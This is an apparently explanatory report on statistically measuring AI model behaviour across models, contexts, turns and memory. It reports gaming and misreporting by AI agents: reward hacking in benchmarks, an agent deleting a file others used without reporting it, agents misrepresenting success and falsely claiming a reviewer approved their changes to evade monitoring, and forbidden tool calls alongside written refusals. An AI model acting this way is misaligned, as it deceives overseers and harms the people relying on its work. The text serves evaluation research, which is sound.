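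In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of publicly available safety results. One of its tests measures a form of rule-breaking called reward hacking, which means satisfying the check on a task while defeating its purpose. Gray Swan ran 20 models as agents in 25 scenarios and averaged each model's cheating rate over the scenarios. The rate was 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon.

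The full range is much wider. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

A rate 78 times as high as another is strong evidence of a difference between models, at least on these scenarios. The order among the best models is less certain, because the interval Faisal gives for Opus 5.5, 1.2 to 7.8 percent, nearly reaches Gemini 4 Neon's estimate.

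The published cheating rates are enough for a rough ICC. The six models already named, together with GPT-6.2 Sol (1.1 percent), Claude Opus 5 (14.1) and Gemini 4 Hydrogen (18.6), have a mean rate of 18.3 percent, so the variance of a single run is 0.183 × 0.817, or 0.149. The variance of the nine rates is 0.046, so differences between models account for 31 percent of the total. Most of that share comes from the two models with the highest rates, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Without them, the mean rate falls to 7.3 percent and the share to 6 percent.

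A mean over scenarios cannot show whether Grok 4.7 cheats in about half the runs of every scenario or in every run of about half the scenarios. The test's design could show this because, according to Faisal, Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. The test therefore includes multiple models, contexts and replays, which a full decomposition needs.

Outsiders can do the calculation only if Gray Swan releases detailed enough results. The scenarios are private, to keep them out of training data, but Faisal reports that the data are free to use and broken down by model and environment. A table of 20 models by 11 environments would show whether the models rank in roughly the same order across environments. Distinguishing a model's weaknesses in particular environments from chance would require the results of individual runs.

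Other experiments on cheating suggest that the context component could be large. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts, running each combination once for a total of 1,518 runs. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0 percent to 8.5 percent when the prompt listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Between those two prompts, the wording accounts for about 9 percent of the variance in single runs. That is more than the choice of model accounts for among the seven better models in Gray Swan's test, though the comparison is loose because the tasks differ. The prompt's effect also depended on the model. Four models cheated more after a warning, but some of those reversals could be chance because each combination was run only once.

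What other agents do can have an even larger effect. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, based on six models, that shared a record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Gray Swan's figures might be very different if its agents worked in teams, and a model's score of 1 percent when working alone doesn't show how it behaves alongside an agent that cheats.

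Grading also limits the accuracy of all these rates. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls its cheating rates lower bounds, because the AI monitor that reads the transcripts may miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting shortcuts in programming tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. Efroni tested several leading models with prompts that revealed different amounts about the shortcut, and released all the environments and run records. Anyone with enough computing power could therefore add the replays and do a full decomposition of this behavior without a judge.

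### Why the shares disagree

The table shows these results alongside two from earlier sections, EigenBench's kindness ratings and the SimpleAudit safety test. The percentages for single answers and single runs, and the 60 percent for sycophancy scores, were calculated from published rates.

| Study | Units | Contexts | Behavior | Share due to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gringras, main study | 5 models | 4 benchmarks in 4 configurations | Safe or unsafe answer | About 1% of single answers; 25% of composite scores (interval 0 to 88%) |
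| Gringras, format experiment | 5 models | 70 sycophancy questions in 2 formats | Resisting a user's opinion | 8% of single answers; 60% of average scores |
| Zhao and colleagues | 80 models | 12 kinds of task, 50 harnesses | 79 features of actions and language | At least 10% of what is left after removing task and harness effects |
| Gray Swan | 9 of 20 models | 25 scenarios | Cheating | 31% of single runs; 6% without the two worst models |
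| EigenBench | 5 models | 5 personas | Kindness | 21% of average scores |
| SimpleAudit | Ordinary models and copies unable to refuse | 8 scenarios, with several auditors and judges | Severity of unsafe behavior | About 39% of conversation scores |

Averaging explains the largest gaps between these percentages, as it did within the format experiment. The 60 percent for sycophancy and the 21 percent for kindness are shares of the variation in average scores, while the 1, 8 and 31 percent are shares of the variation in single answers or runs. In single answers, sycophancy depends less on the model than cheating does, although comparing 60 with 31 would suggest the opposite.

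Gringras's two experiments put the model effect at 1 percent and 8 percent because one covers a broader range of contexts than the other. The main study, which gives the lower figure, includes four behaviors, and a model's strength on one often offsets its weakness on another. The format experiment's figure comes from sycophancy alone, on which the models differed widely. The lower figure is relevant to a buyer who wants a generally safe model and the higher one to a buyer who worries about flattery in particular, so neither is the better estimate overall.

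The choice of models affects the results as much as the choice of contexts. SimpleAudit's researchers deliberately included models that could not refuse, so a large model effect was almost guaranteed. Gray Swan did not choose Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash for their bad behavior, but including them also increases the model effect. Zhao and colleagues kept only features that reached 10 percent, so their figure is a minimum for those features and cannot be generalized to all agent behavior.

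None of these studies uses a random sample of ordinary conversations, where the model would probably account for much less of the variation in single outcomes. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions, some from a public collection and some from Transluce, the research organization where Zhang works. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of sessions. They seriously evaded monitoring in another 2 percent or so, for example by falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved their changes.

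As the logistic example in the previous section showed, the choice of model explains little of the variance when failures are that rare. If half the sessions came from a model that misrepresents its success 1 percent of the time and half from one that does so 3 percent of the time, the choice of model would explain 0.5 percent of the variance.

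## When sensitivity to context is itself a stable property

A model can have a stable character even if the choice of model explains only 0.5 percent of the variance, because a context affects a reply only through the model's weights. A model that softens its criticism for upset users will do so again whenever a researcher replays those conversations, apart from variation due to random sampling. The model-by-context interaction, which captures how one model's reactions differ from other models', therefore describes the model just as its average does. The context component also consists of models' reactions, but only those they share.

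### If-then patterns in children

Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, made a similar argument about people. They proposed that people have stable if-then patterns as well as average tendencies. One person gets irritated when others ignore her, and another when others tell him personal stories, yet the two may be equally irritable overall. Psychologists who followed Epstein averaged each person's behavior over many situations and treated the remaining variation as error. Mischel and Shoda compare this to studying only climate. Knowing that San Francisco is cooler and wetter than Los Angeles is useful, but it doesn't explain the weather on a particular day.

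Their main evidence came from a summer camp, where observers watched children aged 7 to 13 for six weeks, for an average of 167 hours per child. The observers recorded behavior such as verbal aggression in five situations: a peer teasing or threatening the child, a peer making a friendly approach, and an adult giving praise, a warning, or a time-out. The researchers then compared each child's behavior in each situation with the other children's. This removed the effect a situation had on everyone and left a profile of the situations in which each child was unusually aggressive or mild.

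They calculated the profiles twice, from separate sets of occasions, and correlated the two versions for each child. The correlations averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial talk. The average would have been zero if children differed only in their overall level of each behavior and the rest was noise, so the patterns were real, though weak for whining and prosocial talk. One child was far more aggressive than others after an adult's warning but less aggressive than others when a peer was friendly, while another was most aggressive when a peer was friendly.

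Earlier studies had defined situations by place or activity, such as the dining hall or woodworking. Mischel and Shoda instead used features that children and staff mentioned when they described one another, because a child who reacts badly to teasing may do so anywhere. The equivalent for a model would be to define situations by features such as "the user sounds upset" instead of by product name.

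Such patterns alone can produce differences in averages. Mischel and Shoda simulated 100 people who differed only in how features of a situation activated their thoughts and feelings. The simulation included no general tendency toward the behavior, yet some people showed more of it than others on average across 15 situations. A model with a high rate of sycophancy may likewise have several specific weaknesses and no general one, so correcting one weakness could leave the others in place.

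### Equal averages, opposite patterns

Suppose two models serve equal numbers of upset users and users who claim to be experts, and all of these users state something false. The models go along with the false claim at these rates:

| | Upset users | Self-described experts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Model Q | 5% | 35% | 20% |

The model component is zero because the models have the same average, and the context component is zero because both kinds of user get agreement 20 percent of the time. The interaction accounts for 14 percent of the variance in single outcomes, and chance for the other 86 percent. An evaluator who looked only at the ICC, which is zero, would conclude that it doesn't matter which model a company chooses.

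A model's average rate of endorsing false claims can depend on who uses it, even when its pattern of responding to context stays the same. In a companion app where 80 percent of users are upset, Model P would endorse false claims 29 percent of the time and Model Q 11 percent. In a research tool where 80 percent of users claim expertise, the rates would be reversed. Real models can also respond in opposite ways to the same change in setup. In Gringras's study, the same scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 more sycophantic and Llama 4 Maverick less so.

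Replays make such a pattern easier to establish in a model than in a person. In the earlier sycophancy example, the interaction had a variance of 16 and replay noise a variance of 50. If a researcher measured a model's profile twice over many contexts, with ten replays per context each time, the two profiles would correlate at about 16 / (16 + 50/10), or 0.76. With 50 replays per context, the correlation would be 0.94.

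However, with enough replays, this correlation approaches 1 for any model whose reactions differ at all from other models', so a high value doesn't show that the pattern extends beyond those contexts. The camp study used a harder test because each profile came from new occasions. A similar test for a model would check whether it flatters a new sample of upset users as it did the first. Suppose only 6 of the 16 comes from the kind of user and the other 10 from details of individual conversations. Two profiles over many kinds of user, each based on ten new conversations per kind, would correlate at about 6 / (6 + (10 + 50)/10), or 0.5.

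Harry and Feng apply the same distinction to simulated people. They separate the response everyone shares to a situation from the response specific to one person, and argue that a good simulation should reproduce both. The person-specific signal was near zero in every system they tested.

### Giving each model its own spread

Fleeson defined a trait as a whole distribution of behavior, so a person's variability is part of the trait. Standard methods often ignore it. As *Fast Estimation and Valid Statistical Inference for Mixed‐Effect Location‐Scale Models* explains, a simple mixed-effects model, the usual tool for repeated measurements, assumes that everyone has the same within-person variance. A location-scale model drops this assumption and estimates both an average (the location) and a variance (the scale) for each unit. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling intraindividual means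 and variances from ecological momentary assessment data*, give its simplest form:

*y* = *β* + *υ* + *ε*

variance of *ε* = exp(*τ* + *ω*)

If the units are models, *y* is the score of one conversation and *β* is the average over all models. *υ* is the difference between this model's average and *β*, and *ε* is the difference between the conversation's score and this model's average. The typical within-model variance is exp(*τ*), and *ω* raises or lowers it for this model. The exponential keeps the variance positive.

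Suppose a judge scores conversations for harmfulness from 0 to 100, and a score above 60 means serious harm. Model R has an average of 40 and a variance of 25. Model S has an average of 38 and a variance of 100, so its *ω* is higher by log 4, or 1.39. If the scores follow a bell curve, Model R goes above 60 in about 1 in 32,000 conversations and Model S in about 1 in 72, which makes Model S more than 400 times as likely to cause serious harm despite its slightly lower average.

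A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It may depend more on how widely a model's behavior varies across contexts, and on the extremes, than on the average, because a thousand harmless conversations don't make up for one in which an agent deletes a hospital's records. People who want a harmful reply will also look for the contexts that produce one. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, so a developer couldn't rely on the average and spread to estimate the extremes and would still have to test the riskiest contexts directly.

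A simpler method is to calculate each unit's standard deviation from its own scores. Wang and colleagues compared this method with the location-scale model on simulated data, using each unit's mean and variability to predict another outcome. The location-scale model gave less biased results in every scenario, partly because a standard deviation from only a few scores, such as five, is unreliable, and the model pulls such estimates toward the group's average. This helps less with AI models, which can each supply thousands of conversations, than with users or system prompts that have only a few each.

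The location-scale model also allows for a link between a unit's average and its spread. Such a link can arise near the end of a scale, where scores have little room to vary. The Change Lab's *Multilevel Model with Heterogeneous Variance (Location-Scale models)* gives a teaching example in which 190 people rated their negative feelings on up to eight days. Each extra point of neuroticism on a five-point scale went with about 22 percent more within-person variance. But neurotic people also had higher averages, and most people's ratings were toward the bottom of the scale. Some of the difference in variance may therefore arise because less neurotic people's ratings had less room to vary.

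When each outcome is yes or no, the average determines the variance of single outcomes, so that variance adds no information beyond the average. The useful measure of spread is how much the failure rate varies between contexts, and estimating it requires replaying each context several times.

### Six agents under three system prompts

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how much agents' behavior changes with the system prompt. They gave six models simulated tools in six fields, including pharmaceuticals, law and IT infrastructure. In 42 scenarios, a user asked for restricted data, usually with a trick such as a false claim of authority. One system prompt was neutral, one added an instruction to check that every action was authorized, and one told the model to call all relevant tools before responding. A run counted as safe if the model attempted no forbidden tool call.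 Software could check this without a judge.

The table shows the percentage of safe runs, and each figure is based on about 750 runs. The last column is the odds of a safe run under a model's best prompt divided by the odds under its worst, calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Neutral | Safety instruction | Tool use encouraged | Range in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
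| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 21 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 29 | 3.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 33 | 4.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 39 | 5.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 45 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 57 | 14.2 |

Cartagena and Teixeira infer from Claude's narrow range that its safety is "largely training-intrinsic", and from GPT-5.2's wide range that much of its safety depends on the prompt.

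Part of the difference between the ranges comes from the percentage scale. Claude was already safe in 80 percent of runs under the neutral prompt, so it had little room to improve. Measured in odds, which account for this, Claude's behavior changes more with the prompt than that of DeepSeek, Grok or Kimi. The comparison with GPT-5.2 depends on whether one measures the relative change in safe runs or in unsafe runs. Between the worst prompt and the best, Claude's unsafe runs fell from 26 to 5 percent, a factor of about five, while GPT-5.2's fell from 84 to 27 percent, a factor of about three.

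The prompt mainly affected whether a model used any tools. Depending on the prompt, Claude called no tools in 66 to 93 percent of runs, and GPT-5.2 in 2 to 67 percent. Among runs with at least one tool call, Claude was safe 24 to 33 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 11 to 15 percent, narrowing the ranges to 9 and 4 points. Cartagena and Teixeira report these figures and attribute Claude's lead mainly to avoiding tools.

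That may be too harsh, because leaving the tools alone is a good response to a request for forbidden data. The study's harmless requests could help settle the question, since a model that uses its tools for those but not for harmful ones is telling the two apart. The published results for harmless requests count forbidden calls rather than all tool use, but the conversation records are public, so other researchers could check whether any model does this.

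Measured in percentage points, Claude's safety rate varied more than GPT-5.2's when the field changed, but less when the system prompt changed. Under the neutral prompt, Claude was safe in 98 percent of runs in human resources but only 49 percent in IT infrastructure, a range of 49 points. GPT-5.2 ranged from 12 percent in education to 48 percent in human resources, or 36 points. Claude's overall figure of 80 percent would mislead a company that wants an agent to manage its servers.

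Even if a model behaved identically under all three prompts, that would not show that its safety comes from training and GPT-5.2's does not, because developers also train models to respond to system prompts. Three prompts are also a tiny sample of those that companies write. The study supports only the narrower conclusion that these models reacted to these prompts by different amounts and sometimes in different directions. Encouraging tool use made five models less safe but raised DeepSeek's safe rate from 21 to 50 percent, mainly because DeepSeek then called fewer tools. Nobody has explained this reaction. Testing other wordings of the same encouragement would show whether it is a stable if-then pattern or specific to the wording of one paragraph.

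The "gap" in the paper's title is between what models write and what they do. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden tool call alongside 79 percent of its written refusals, compared with 7 percent for Claude. A judge that saw only the text would have counted all of these responses as refusals.

### Imagined life events and irrelevant stories

*PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a change of situation alters models' answers to a Big Five questionnaire. The study covered four models and two agent frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL, both running GPT-4o-mini. Each system answered the questionnaire before and after a prompt placed it in one of six locations, such as a bar or a workplace, or one of six life events, such as marriage or job loss. This produced 39,240 trait records.

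Some scores changed substantially on a scale with a maximum of 60. After an imagined divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6. Claude Sonnet 4's conscientiousness and agreeableness both fell by more than 12 points. AutoGen's conscientiousness fell by almost 20 points in several locations, while GPT-4o-mini's usually fell by about 2 on its own. AutoGen was running on GPT-4o-mini, so the difference must come from AutoGen's software and prompts.

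Yet AutoGen's scores were very repeatable within each situation. The ICC for repeated runs was 0.93 before the change of situation and 0.91 after it, the highest of the five systems listed. A system can therefore change greatly between situations and still react to each one consistently. The ICCs are probably too high, because Yu and colleagues reran any assessment whose averaged runs had a reliability below 0.8.

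The score changes are weak evidence about dispositions. The prompt included the instruction "immerse yourself fully in this situation" and some of the model's earlier answers, so a changed score may only mean that the model was playing a part as requested. The comparison with people is also unreliable. In the published table, Claude's coefficient for divorce is 0.071, lower than the 0.114 for marriage, although the text describes the effects of divorce as among the largest.

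Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, changed the context without asking the model to react to it. They collected 30 short stories and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant in tone and irrelevant to the moral question that followed. One story might describe a picnic and another a foul smell. They then gave models moral questions from three existing benchmarks, with and without these distractors. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so the shifts they measured could not come from random sampling.

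In dilemmas with no clearly right answer, putting a story before the question moved the probability of choosing a given action by 10 to 21 points on average, depending on the model. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing the right action by 30 points. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by at most 9 points in any model, so most of Llama's drop must have come from having any story at all. Tone mattered much more when models judged other people's behavior. Unpleasant stories raised Gemma-3-4B's probability of answering "It's wrong" by 48 points compared with no story, and by 53 compared with neutral ones.

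Shaw and colleagues report the average size of the shifts separately from the average net change, in which opposite shifts cancel out. On long Reddit posts about everyday conflicts, the shifts averaged up to 28 points in size but went in different directions in different models. Telling models to ignore irrelevant details did not reliably reduce the effect, and it made the effect larger for Gemma and Llama. Most of the models were small, and GPT-4.1 reacted less than the others, so current leading models may be less sensitive.

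### Which patterns count as dispositions

Llama's reaction to an irrelevant story is reproducible, but researchers disagree about whether such a reaction is a disposition. Some reserve the word for what persists across contexts. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, follow the psychologist Gordon Allport, who saw a trait as a single tendency that takes different forms. An agreeable person may comfort a friend in one situation and accept a compromise in another.

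Zhang and colleagues looked for such tendencies inside a model with 8 billion weights. They wrote pairs of opposite reactions to the same situation and searched for internal features that were active for one but not the other. One feature was active in 347 of 500 conscientious reactions and only 31 of the 500 opposite ones. Strengthening or weakening the selected features changed the model's advice in a separate set of situations, in the direction expected for the trait. This is good evidence that one internal feature can influence behavior in many contexts, but it doesn't show how conscientious the unaltered model is.

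Mischel and Shoda consider a stable conditional pattern part of personality. Ordinary dispositions are often conditional too. Salt, for example, is soluble even though it dissolves only when wet. Shaw and colleagues note that some philosophers similarly defend character traits by redefining them as sensitive to situations.

Requiring a behavior to persist across contexts leaves no way to distinguish Models P and Q, which both endorse false claims 20 percent of the time. Few language model behaviors would meet a strict version of this requirement, because a context can include an instruction to do the opposite.

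Counting every reproducible pattern as a disposition is too permissive. With fixed weights, even a model's reaction to a misplaced comma is reproducible, so the model would have as many dispositions as there are contexts, and a list of them would not help predict its behavior in a new one. A reasonable compromise is to require that a pattern predict behavior in new contexts that share some feature. This would exclude "gives this reply to this prompt" but could allow "flatters users who sound upset." The remaining disagreement is about how wide a range of contexts a pattern must cover.

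The choice affects how an evaluator should work, since nobody can list every context. Twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether the user is upset or whether the agent can delete files, make more than a million combinations. An evaluator who requires persistence should sample contexts as widely as possible and look for exceptions. Even if a model behaved well in 42 randomly chosen kinds of context, it could still behave badly in about 7 percent of all kinds, by the 3/*n* rule.

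An evaluator who accepts conditional patterns can test them by changing one feature at a time and replaying the conversation, then changing features in pairs. Twenty features make 190 pairs, which is manageable. But these tests can't show the effect of a feature that nobody thought to vary, and few people would have thought of putting a story about a bad smell before a moral question. They also don't give an overall failure rate unless the evaluator knows how often each condition occurs in use.

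A developer who relies on conditional results therefore has reason to keep the product within the tested conditions and to watch for conversations that fall outside them. Shaw and colleagues compare this to the advice some philosophers give recovering alcoholics to avoid bars. Shaw and colleagues suggest, for example, that an application could gather the facts of a case in one step, then give the model only the essential ones when requesting a decision.

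## Change within a conversation, through memory and across versions

Tested conditions can also change over time. If every conversation starts blank and the weights stay fixed, the order of a model's conversations doesn't matter. Order does matter within a conversation, because each reply becomes part of the context for the next. It also matters across conversations when stored memory carries material forward or when a provider replaces the model, sometimes without changing its name.

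To analyze turns within a conversation, the analyst needs a statistical model in which each score depends on the one before. If the AI model has memory across conversations, the analysis needs a level for the user, between the AI model and the conversation. The analyst also has to treat each version of the AI model as a separate unit, because an update in the middle of a study is like a different person taking over a participant's diary.

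### How one turn carries into the next

The simplest model of this dependence is the first-order autoregressive model, which psychologists use to study how long a mood lasts:

*y*(*t*) = *μ* + *φ* × (*y*(*t* − 1) − *μ*) + *e*(*t*)

Here *y*(*t*) is the score of turn *t*, *μ* is the average the scores return to, *φ* is the share of the previous turn's deviation from *μ* that carries over, and *e*(*t*) is whatever is new in turn *t*. "First-order" means that only the previous turn enters the equation directly.

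Suppose a judge scores each reply for sycophancy from 0 to 100, with *μ* = 40 and *φ* = 0.5. An emotional message pushes the third reply up to 56, which is 16 above the average. If nothing else affects the scores, the expected scores of the next four replies are 48, 44, 42 and 41. The expected score would return to 40 by the next reply if *φ* were 0, but would still be above 50 four replies later if *φ* were 0.9.

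A model's carryover comes through the text in its context, so a researcher can look for the cause by editing that text. The researcher rewrites the third reply so that it scores 40, keeps the user's messages the same and runs the fourth turn again. If the fourth score falls from about 48 to about 40, the earlier reply caused the carryover, and if it stays at about 48, the user's messages did. The test works only if the user's next message still makes sense after the edit.

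The model can also influence the user. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) labeled messages in simulated conversations for different kinds of mind attribution and estimated how each message affected the next, controlling for the previous label. One kind of user message made one kind of reply 10.9 percentage points more likely and another kind of reply 2.6 points more likely. Those replies had smaller effects on the user's next message, of 2.1 and 1.1 points. AI models played the users, so real people may react more or less strongly.

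### Two hundred turns are not two hundred observations

When neighboring turns resemble each other, each new turn adds less information than an independent observation would. For estimating the average score of a long conversation, the effective number of turns is about:

effective number = *n* × (1 − *φ*) / (1 + *φ*)

With *φ* = 0.5, a coding session of 200 turns gives about as much information as 67 independent turns. But for estimating the model's average behavior in general, the session counts as only one conversation, because all 200 turns come from one user working on one problem.

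*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) measured the correlation between consecutive turns in 202 conversations that four German speakers held with four chat services. Across 66 measures, the average correlation ranged from −0.39 to 0.92. It was highest for running totals, which include earlier turns.

When a researcher correlates two measures across turns, the loss of information depends on the product of their two autocorrelations:

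effective number = *n* × (1 − *φ*₁*φ*₂) / (1 + *φ*₁*φ*₂)

In Schessl's example, a measure with autocorrelation 0.8 and a label with autocorrelation 0.33 have a correlation of 0.15 over 200 turns. An ordinary test gives *p* = 0.034, which most researchers would report as a finding. Because of the autocorrelation, the effective sample size is only about 117, which gives *p* = 0.11.

This formula ignores lasting differences between conversations, which can matter more. One running measure had a correlation of 0.186 with a label for manipulative replies across 11,395 turns, which would be overwhelmingly significant in an ordinary test. When Schessl randomly resampled whole conversations with replacement 2,000 times and recalculated the correlation each time, *p* was 0.059. Subtracting each conversation's average from its turns reduced the correlation to 0.024. The measure mostly distinguished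 between conversations and would have been almost useless for finding the manipulative turns within one.

Of 65 associations that passed the ordinary tests, 30 failed when Schessl accounted for the dependence between turns in the same conversation. That share doesn't generalize. One person supplied 79 percent of the turns, and the share was 0 to 5 percent in three public collections of dialogue. Resampling whole conversations is still an easy precaution.

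### Drift over ten turns and over long coding sessions

In the autoregressive model, scores keep returning to the same average. Drift means that the average moves as the conversation goes on. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) looked for drift in eight models with 1 to 27 billion weights. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every reply, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, and they kept these questions and answers out of the continuing conversation. They also estimated the same four states from the model's internal activity while it was writing the reply, before asking for any rating.

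The ratings and the internal measures both drifted, often in opposite directions. Between the first turn and the tenth, the average ratings rose by 0.30 to 0.86 points for all four states. The internal measures of happiness, interest and focus fell by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations, and only the one for impulsivity rose. Asking the question shifted the internal measures by a median of about 3 standard deviations, much more than ten turns of conversation did. The ratings are therefore poor evidence of the state before the question, whatever the internal measures represent.

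Much of the drift occurred between the first and second turns. The internal measure of happiness fell by 0.63 standard deviations from turn 1 to turn 10 but by only 0.17 from turn 2 to turn 10, and the drift in focus was no longer significant when the first turn was excluded. Only the first reply has no earlier reply in its context, so part of the drift may be the difference between having some history and having none.

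Martorell and Bianchi also found a median correlation of 0.50 between internal measures at the start of consecutive replies. That figure should not be used as *φ*, because they subtracted the average for each turn but not for each conversation. A conversation about burnout is likely to differ from one about sourdough throughout, and such differences would produce a correlation even if no turn affected the next.

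*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied much longer histories, using 57 real coding sessions donated by 29 people. The researchers copied each session at several points and asked the model a fixed set of questions in the copies, such as which programming language it liked best. A judge scored from 0 to 3 how well each answer kept to an assistant's usual impersonal manner. For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions after an equally long stretch of meaningless filler.

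In a test of 23 models on one session of 9,643 steps, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler on the five questions most closely related to coding. However, when a single model was tested on all 57 sessions, the gap was already there a tenth of the way through and shrank slightly afterward. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had similar effects. The gap seems to come from having real coding work in the context, whatever its order, so it is closer to an ordinary context effect than to gradual change.

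The size of the effect is uncertain, because five judges disagreed even about whether the average gap across sessions was positive or negative, although they agreed more on which models changed most. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), by contrast, found that coding conversations were generally stable. It tracked the internal activity of three models, which moved away from their usual assistant character most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy. The two results are compatible, because a model could stay in character while writing code and still answer a personal question differently afterward.

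### When the user keeps pushing

Whether a model gives in to pressure late in a conversation matters more for safety than whether it names a favorite programming language. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models in 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy. In each five-reply conversation, a simulated user followed a plan of increasing pressure and adapted it to the model's answers. The share of conversations with at least one sycophantic failure ranged from 26.2 percent for Grok 4.6 to 64.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

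In 94 percent of the failures, the sentence that the judge cited came after the first of the five replies. If failures were spread evenly across the replies, the figure would already be 80 percent. The most common failure, abandoning a sound position under pressure, also can't happen in a first reply. And because the pressure grows by design, the result can't show that length alone weakens a model. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that models gave fewer safe replies as users repeated the same harmful request, and attributes the decline to persistence rather than the number of turns.

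A researcher could separate the effects of pressure and conversation length by keeping the final message fixed and changing what comes before it. One version would open with four rounds of pressure, another with four rounds of harmless talk of the same length, and a third would contain only the final message. If the model gives way only after the pressure, length is not the cause.

Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) used matched histories of this kind in *Lost in Delusion*. They simulated 16-turn conversations in which a user's distress grew on a fixed schedule and ended in talk of harm. They paired each one with a conversation that had the same opening turns and schedule, but whose user also held a delusional belief. The delusion made models up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the user to help. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were nearly unaffected, while three smaller models failed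 badly.

The failures were more common when the model had already accepted more of the user's premises. That is consistent with carryover from earlier replies, but a more persuasive story from the user could also have caused both the acceptance and the failures. Rewriting the early replies to question the premises, then rerunning the later turns, would help distinguish these explanations. Aquilina and colleagues' statistical model gave each conversation its own average, so it didn't treat the turns as independent. But it assumed that the first turn resembles the sixteenth as closely as it resembles the second, whereas under autoregression the resemblance fades as turns get further apart. An analyst can include both a conversation average and an autoregressive term.

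### The same question in 800 accounts

Researchers usually test a model through stateless calls, which give the model the question but nothing about the person asking. *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compared the answers from such calls with those people get in their own accounts. The researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, who logged in, pasted in 13 prompts and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers also sent the prompts to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through stateless calls at a temperature of 1.

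Nine prompts each asked for five recommendations, such as companies, films or restaurants. Stateless calls recommended Tesla 93 percent of the time and Patagonia 91 percent, compared with 35 and 37 percent in people's accounts. Answers varied more in the accounts for all nine prompts and on all three measures. Answers also varied more in the accounts for two medical questions that each had one correct answer, so differences in what suits each person may not fully explain the variation.

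Random sampling can't explain the gap by itself, because the stateless calls used it too. But stored memory is only one possible cause. A chat product also has its own system prompt and tools, and the study compared products with bare models rather than accounts with memory on and off. Measuring how much the answers depended on the user would require repeating questions in the same account.

Few researchers can recruit 800 people for every test, so Wang and colleagues also tried three kinds of simulated user. The first placed a random earlier conversation from WildChat before the question, the second used the most relevant WildChat history instead, and the third gave the model a short description of the person asking. Both kinds of history produced less variety in recommendations than real accounts did, while the descriptions tended to produce more. For one medical question, real accounts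 gave all four possible answers. Only the descriptions came close to that range, and more of the answers were correct.

Simulated users could vary as much as real ones while giving different answers, so a similar amount of variety doesn't make them realistic. The history and description methods still showed how far personalization might move a benchmark score. On 514 questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, scores differed among ten simulated users by about 3.7 points, the gap between the first and fifth models on a public ranking. For 23 percent of the questions put to GPT-4o mini, at least one of ten users with a random history got an answer that had not appeared in ten stateless runs. Some of that is chance, since an answer with a 10 percent probability in every run has a 23 percent chance of being absent from one set of ten and present in the next. A fair comparison would check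 how often a second set of ten stateless runs also produces new answers.

### What stored memory can do to an answer

*PersistBench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy as a failure in which the user's stored beliefs or attributes sway an answer that should be neutral and factual. For instance, a model with a stored note that the user distrusts a vaccine might later give a less firm answer about the vaccine's safety.

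Accurate notes can also make a model's answers worse. *Memadapter* (2026) took test cases from three benchmarks and kept only those in which the stored information was correct and relevant to the task. Accuracy fell from 96.0 percent without memory to 77.3 percent with it. Of the answers that were right without memory, 19.4 percent became wrong, and all of these wrong answers followed the stored information. The benchmarks collect cases in which memory is likely to mislead, so the drop would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

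Memory can also help. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that correct stored information led models to change wrong answers to right ones as readily as mistaken information led them to change right answers to wrong ones. Sycophancy also fell sharply when the stored conversation included the user admitting the mistake. A test with only misleading memories would exaggerate the harm, and one that averages results across helpful and misleading memories could show no effect.

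### Testing whether conversations start blank

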